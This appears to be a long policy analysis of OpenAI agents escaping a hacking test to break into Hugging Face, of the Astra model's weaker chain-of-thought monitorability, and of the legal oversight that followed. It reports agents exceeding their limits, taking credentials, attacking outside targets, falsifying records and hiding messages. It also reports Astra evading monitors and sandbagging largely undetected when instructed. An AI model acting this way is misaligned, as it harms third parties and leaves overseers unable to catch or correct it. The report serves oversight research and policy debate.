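OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that they had accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the AI graders that scored each attempt during training. A model could in principle have learned to write reasoning that the graders scored highly.

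OpenAI found the mistake with a new system that searches training runs for it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence about the mistake's effect. OpenAI had used the faulty grader on 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models. The review gives a higher figure for Anthropic, 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

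OpenAI found no sign of serious damage. The graders' scores did not measurably change when they could see the reasoning, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its monitorability.

Redwood Research mostly agreed. According to the review, the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about using the affected models. The remaining concern is that there could be a rare effect that OpenAI's measurements would miss. For example, a model might mention a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader might penalise only those. That would be about 15 in every million attempts, too few to change the average scores but perhaps enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal.

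Whether so few examples could have this effect depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret. The review estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed something this worrying. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal a harmful action as the model carried it out. The main loss would be an early warning about the model's goals.

The review also argues that other causes may matter more than accidental grading of a model's reasoning. Developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, which can pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. Training that grades only final answers can also change how a model reasons. Preventing accidental grading is worthwhile, but it may not be enough.

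Accidental grading probably does not explain the change in Astra. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that nothing in Astra's training put significant direct pressure on its reasoning.

### How Astra's monitorability changed

OpenAI measures monitorability by giving a model a task and asking a second model, the monitor, what the first one did. For example, the monitor might be asked whether a hint changed the model's answer or whether the model cheated on a programming task. OpenAI then compares the monitor's verdict with the facts.

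The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it passes. A monitor that catches 90% of the real cases and passes 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it passes no harmless cases.

| What the monitor reads | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
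| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

The main cause is that Astra's reasoning is shorter and sometimes empty, and it often lacks the evidence the monitor needs. When Astra reasons at length, most of the gap disappears.

In two of the tests, the gap remained even then. Something in the task had influenced Astra's answer, but its reasoning gave a different, plausible explanation. In another test, Astra described cheating as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often said outright that it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

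Astra's better score on actions is partly misleading. In one test, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding what it had done, and OpenAI found no sign that it was trying less hard to hide its actions.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tests this with harmless style instructions, such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can follow such instructions may also be able to leave incriminating details out of its reasoning. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI does not yet know why.

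Britain's AISI tested how well Astra solves competition mathematics without written steps, measuring the difficulty of problems in minutes. Astra succeeded half the time at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. OpenAI has no plans to offer a version of Astra with the reasoning switched off, but Astra can already do more with little or no written reasoning.

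AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, though it was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Outside organisations may also lack access to much of the reasoning. AISI planned to monitor its own hacking tests by reading the summaries of Astra's reasoning that OpenAI provides, but up to 80% of these were missing in long simulated attacks.

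### When OpenAI told Astra to escape notice

Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when OpenAI instructs it to. In one set of tests, Astra had to do an ordinary programming job and secretly sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems. Monitors that read only the model's reasoning missed Astra's sabotage much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A sensitive monitor that read everything and was designed for the test missed almost none of it.

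The system OpenAI uses performed worse than the specialised monitor. Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert. A lower-priority alert could still bring the case to someone's attention, but more slowly.

In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when the instructions did not mention a monitor. It caught considerably fewer when OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, although nobody had asked Astra to hide. A monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

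OpenAI's monitors are weakest against sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and avoid detection. A monitor built to spot sandbagging in the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's cases. The first automated reviewer in OpenAI's regular system, which is also given the model's actions, caught 2.1% of them.

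Watching the model's actions helps little here because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag in secret, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably." This matters beyond monitoring because OpenAI relies on test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The sandbagging tests measured what Astra can do when instructed, though, so they are not evidence that it sandbags on its own.

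OpenAI looked for steganography in Astra's reasoning, meaning real reasoning concealed inside ordinary text about something else, and found none. Astra and a second model had to solve difficult mathematics problems in secret while doing a programming job. OpenAI chose problems that Astra normally needs at least 1,000 tokens to solve. Neither model solved them without the monitor noticing.

That is reassuring about long, complicated plans. But the monitor had been told to look for mathematics, and it might do worse without such a specific clue. The result also covers only tasks that require written reasoning, and Astra needs written reasoning for fewer tasks than earlier models did.

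### Does Astra behave better, or is it harder to catch?

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's programming tasks, with another AI model simulating the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Neither received a flag at the highest level, which covers behaviour that is part of a wider misaligned plan.

"Serious" here means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took the service's secret key and used it to read internal messages without asking. Less serious flags also became rarer, falling from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. Flags for credential searches became more common, which is a concern because the July attack depended on credentials that agents had found.

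The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of the misbehaviour the monitor catches. OpenAI says it judged misalignment in this simulation from the models' reasoning, which is less revealing in Astra's case. If each model had misbehaved seriously 81 times, a monitor that caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases and 42% of Astra's would have produced 73 and 34 flags, the same numbers OpenAI reported.

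A drop in detection is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because serious actions such as deleting stored data are often recognisable without the reasoning. But any drop would make the improvement look bigger than it was.

A model's awareness that it is being tested causes a similar problem. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check can exclude only tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less than Sol does.

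Tests that focus on what the models did are better evidence:

| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a second model's refusal to allow an action | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software, without rules on when to ask the user | 18.8% | 3.4% |
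| The same, with the rules that users' agents normally have | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the training could not have included them. Together, the results of these tests and the honeypot results make it likely that Astra really respects boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, so the results don't establish how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Apollo therefore said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

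AISI's results were less favourable. In simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning whether a target was allowed and then attacked anyway. It also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and AISI is still investigating how much that affected its behaviour.

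Those runs also show that Astra's reasoning still contains useful evidence. Without it, AISI would have found it harder to tell an agent that misunderstood its limits from one that had considered them and gone ahead.

### The case for relying on it now

This kind of monitoring is well suited to attacks like the one in July, which take many steps, leave visible actions and seem to require planning that Astra cannot yet hide. In OpenAI's monitorability tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions.

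An attack is also harder to conceal when many agents take part. Suppose 700 agents joined an attack and each had a 99% chance of keeping the attack out of its reasoning. If their chances were independent, the probability that all 700 kept it hidden would be less than one in a thousand. But agents that run on the same model are likely to fail or succeed in similar ways, so the real probability could be much higher.

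In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters argues that reading chains of thought offers little practical protection, because finding trouble in one record is different from raising the alarm across millions. OpenAI's staged system is meant to solve this problem. The sabotage tests suggest that it has not fully succeeded, since it sometimes did not give Astra's sabotage a high enough priority to page anyone.

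In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, outside testers Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before the changes OpenAI announced in August.

Küsters is right that a readable chain of thought is not enough on its own, but that is a reason to improve the alerts. If OpenAI stopped reading the model's reasoning, it would have less evidence and no better way to sort it. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher and a lead author of the 2025 paper on monitorability, said that readable reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to Transformer, a publication about AI.

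### The case that it is temporary

Korbak also said he was "deeply worried" by the decline. The day after Astra's release, Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that safety experts were similarly concerned because the model appears to write out less of its reasoning.

If future models show a similar decline, OpenAI expects that it will soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The company is investigating whether it can reverse the growth in Astra's control over its reasoning. Until it knows the cause, it cannot be confident that the next model will be easier to monitor. The same uncertainty applies to the large reinforcement learning run that OpenAI restarted in August, because Astra's control grew during this kind of training.

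OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It does not specify the limit in the system card, and without a published number, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a future model has crossed it.

OpenAI describes the model's alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, but it also uses monitoring to judge how well aligned a model is. If the monitors get worse, OpenAI becomes less able to catch misbehaviour and has less reason to believe that misbehaviour is rare.

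### What activation classifiers add

Activation classifiers, the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring, use the model's internal numbers rather than what it writes, so they can still detect some problems when the reasoning is short, misleading or missing. They are a useful addition for Astra in particular because its reasoning is often too brief for a monitor to judge.

Classifiers that read a model's internal patterns may miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has labelled. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs poorly, is especially difficult to label because developers must first know which poor results were deliberate. Further training can also change a model's internal patterns, so a classifier that worked on one version may need retraining for the next.

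A classifier's output is also harder to act on than a written plan. It can show that an agent is probably preparing to steal data, but not which data or why, as a written plan often does. Staff need those details to decide quickly whether an alarm is false, and they have to get them from the later stages.

In the system card, OpenAI says it is still investigating alternatives to reading chains of thought, including methods based on activations. It also mentions "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour, and says that a combination of methods may keep its models monitorable.

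## Who outside OpenAI can check its account or make it act?

Outsiders can check most of OpenAI's account only if the company gives them access. California's attorney general and the European Commission can demand more, and both began asking questions after the attack on Hugging Face. But no law in force clearly required OpenAI to report the attack to anyone.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

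Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took the closest outside look at the attack, working at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

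METR's visit was originally planned for two days. Its team started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team noted gaps in its drafts, OpenAI invited it back twice. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from any agent on the test whose record mentioned the main message board. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report because of the return visits.

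METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, because the team needed AI agents to get through about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI's anti-hacking filters hindered this work until OpenAI gave the team access without them. Other companies' filters had hindered Hugging Face in much the same way. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

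OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the other message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. The two sides also agreed that the team would not assess how the behaviour arose in training, how far the security breach went, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

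METR's report therefore can't confirm much of what OpenAI has said about the repairs or the causes of the attack. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication either. OpenAI drew on METR's findings in writing that report, so the two reports are not always independent sources where they agree.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one. It also cut some context about how it had trained and used the internal research model. METR says that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

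### How independent was it?

Some readers objected strongly to these terms in the comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report on the discussion site LessWrong. One called the team far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. This reader praised the researchers' work, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

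Others on the site were more positive. One pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return when the first set of data was inadequate, and another thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's own account.

METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent" and describes OpenAI's staff as very forthcoming. But it also acknowledges a conflict, because it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR says this influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

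OpenAI does not appear to have controlled the report, which disagrees with the company about the agents' main motive and describes at length how agents tampered with their own records. The more serious limit is on what the team could ask. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers did a good job but hardly touched on OpenAI's "organizational failures". For example, the alert of 27 June fell within the agreed period, but none of the seven questions covered why staff let the test continue.

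### The access METR wants

METR had published a proposal for such investigations the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. It wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder, an investigation should establish what drove the agents, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, which parts of training reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

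Comparing the proposal with what the team got at OpenAI shows where the investigation fell short:

| Access in METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | Transcripts with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
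| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the deepest investigations, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

The team had better access to records of the attack than to anything that could explain it. Without access to the main model, the researchers couldn't replay a decision many times with small changes, which is how Anthropic found that one of its models had probably stopped an attack by luck.

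OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either, but it kept copies. Investigators could still run the model later in an isolated environment if OpenAI agreed or an authority required it.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts. The six days at OpenAI fit this narrower kind. Since then, METR and Redwood Research have tested OpenAI's monitoring from the inside, but nobody outside the company has published the deeper investigation of the model's training.

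### OpenAI's own oversight bodies

Two bodies inside OpenAI have a formal role in checking its models. One is the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations under the Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI's leaders can overrule them.

The other is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require further safeguards or stop a release. It has some outside backing, because these powers are part of commitments OpenAI made to state authorities when it restructured as a for-profit company in 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement that requires a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

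This gives the committee more independence from OpenAI's managers than the Safety Advisory Group has. But its power over releases does little to control models that OpenAI doesn't intend to release, and such a model led the July attack. The committee also answers to OpenAI's board, so the public learns its reasoning only if OpenAI chooses to publish it.

### Government tests of Astra

Britain's AISI did the best-documented government testing of Astra, and its results were useful partly because they were less flattering than OpenAI's own.

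But AISI tests models by agreement with their developers, and its access depends on what they provide, as with the missing summaries of Astra's reasoning.

The US government's role is less clear, because OpenAI did not name the government agencies it promised in August to work with. The government got early access to Astra's full hacking abilities, but using a model to defend government systems is different from checking OpenAI's safety claims.

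### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53, the first American law that makes AI developers report safety incidents, took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives the largest developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

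At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the law covers only incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

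The law's wording is a little broader than that. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The exclusion for tests is part of this fourth kind and covers evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, which is not the same as deceiving OpenAI.

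The state's reading is probably right, but not simply because the events happened in a test. The July agents arguably came close to the fourth kind, since METR found that about 7% of those it studied had falsified parts of their own records. But the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer more than OpenAI's staff, and to qualify, the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

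Under SB 53, the largest developers must also send the emergency office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers*. These summaries cover a developer's own forecasts of danger, so the state wouldn't necessarily learn from them that agents had taken over a server.

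The law exempts both the incident reports and the summaries from public records requests, so the public would not see them. State lawmakers and the governor can receive incident reports, but possibly with trade secrets removed, as CalMatters (2025) reported before the law took effect. From 2027, the emergency office will publish a report on the incidents reported to it.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

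Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress when he made this claim and had reason to defend his bill, but the audits at least would have let someone outside OpenAI regularly examine its safety practices. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

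New York's RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, did not apply because it is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027.

### Would an earlier report have helped?

A reporting duty would have changed little once OpenAI understood what had happened. The company found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day, well within both states' time limits.

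The warnings before the attack are a better test. If a law had required OpenAI to report any case in which agents took control of OpenAI's own systems, a 72-hour limit starting from the 27 June alert would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before agents first extracted Hugging Face's secrets. A 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

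Even the shorter limit would have helped only if somebody at OpenAI had recognised the incident as reportable. The responders on 27 June saw no need to stop the test, but a legal duty to report might have made them consult the company's lawyers or leaders, the step at which the warning stalled.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering an attack like this. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". These developers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's published template for such reports and notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

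The Act's definition of a serious incident appears in the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
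- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The attack on Hugging Face does not clearly fit any one kind. Stolen code and hijacked servers could count as harm to property, but it is debatable whether the harm was serious, since Hugging Face found that the agents had used little of their access. Exposed personal data could put the attack in the third kind. The draft guidance does not settle the question for OpenAI because it does not cover reports under Article 55.

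OpenAI could argue that the Act exempts its internal research model, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and weaker still once agents running on either model were breaking into another company's real servers.

OpenAI did file a formal report on a different case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. The Commission confirmed the filing in September but would not say when it had received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise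 about the measures a company plans to take.

It is less clear what OpenAI filed about Hugging Face. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed EU officials about separate cases of unauthorised hacking by their systems. This could mean a formal report under Article 55 or a less formal notice.

The Commission also gained stronger powers in August. It can now inspect advanced models, demand technical records, question staff and order changes, and it has opened confidential channels for employees who suspect violations. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 AI companies on 26 August, its first regulatory step under the Act. The Commission could use its powers to examine questions that METR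 had agreed to leave alone, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. But the number of requests suggests a broad survey more than an investigation of one attack.

### Attorneys general and Congress

In the United States, state attorneys general have done more than Congress. By early September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack, and he said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He is also watching whether AI companies comply with California's consumer protection, data security and privacy laws, so his oversight does not depend on SB 53 applying. The 2025 restructuring agreement also gives him leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over its competitors. Months before the attack, his office told the company that California had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products, according to The Standard's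 *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. He does not appear to have announced a result by early December.

A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers. It told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, including those on the pre-release model and on how the company discovered the breach, City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported. Those records would matter to any later inquiry into what staff knew in May and June. The coalition's case, as summarised in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, is wrong to describe the July event as the "release" of an experimental model. The model escaped from an internal test, which is why the reporting laws barely covered it.

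Mission Local found that members of Congress had also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. A member's letter does not oblige a company to hand anything over, but a committee can issue a subpoena. Democrats will control the House committees from January.

Criminal law has played little visible part. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing on purpose would probably have violated the main US law against hacking. Intent is harder to show here because no one at OpenAI told the agents to attack.

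### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced a bill that would let the federal government order an AI company to slow down or shut off a model. The published draft is timestamped 13 July, the last day of the attack and before anyone had disclosed it, so the attack cannot have been the original reason for the bill.

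The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. The department would have to write the detailed rules within 90 days after the bill becomes law, and would have to consider milder steps such as slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities.

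After a covered incident, the department could order any of these actions, but it would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check this through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The company could appeal within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

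Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The department could also subpoena documents and testimony. Non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws, as in California.

As drafted, however, the bill might not have covered the July attack. It lists these covered incidents:

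- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, meaning that a model pursues a goal its developer did not intend

All of them must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

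A lawyer could answer that the testing ended when the agents left the sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the agents were still working on their test when they broke in.

The money thresholds create another gap. A model counts only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exclude every new model in its first year, including Astra, which was released in September 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. The department could close that gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. The bill doesn't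 require it to update the definition of an incident, so Congress would probably have to fix the testing exclusion.

A shutdown switch would also not have addressed OpenAI's main problem in July, which was that the company did not know it needed to stop its agents. It could stop them once it decided to. The powers to subpoena and inspect would have been more useful, since they could have established who saw the early warnings and why nobody acted on them.

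By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, because otherwise the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. He will be in a better position to promote it by then, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. Progress on AI laws has been slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached a full House vote.

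A second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals more directly with outside checking, covering risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in those areas, which could prevent California from closing the gap in SB 53. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November to let states keep stricter laws, but no revised text had appeared by the end of the month. Lieu says he would reject a bill that made federal standards the most a state could require, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.
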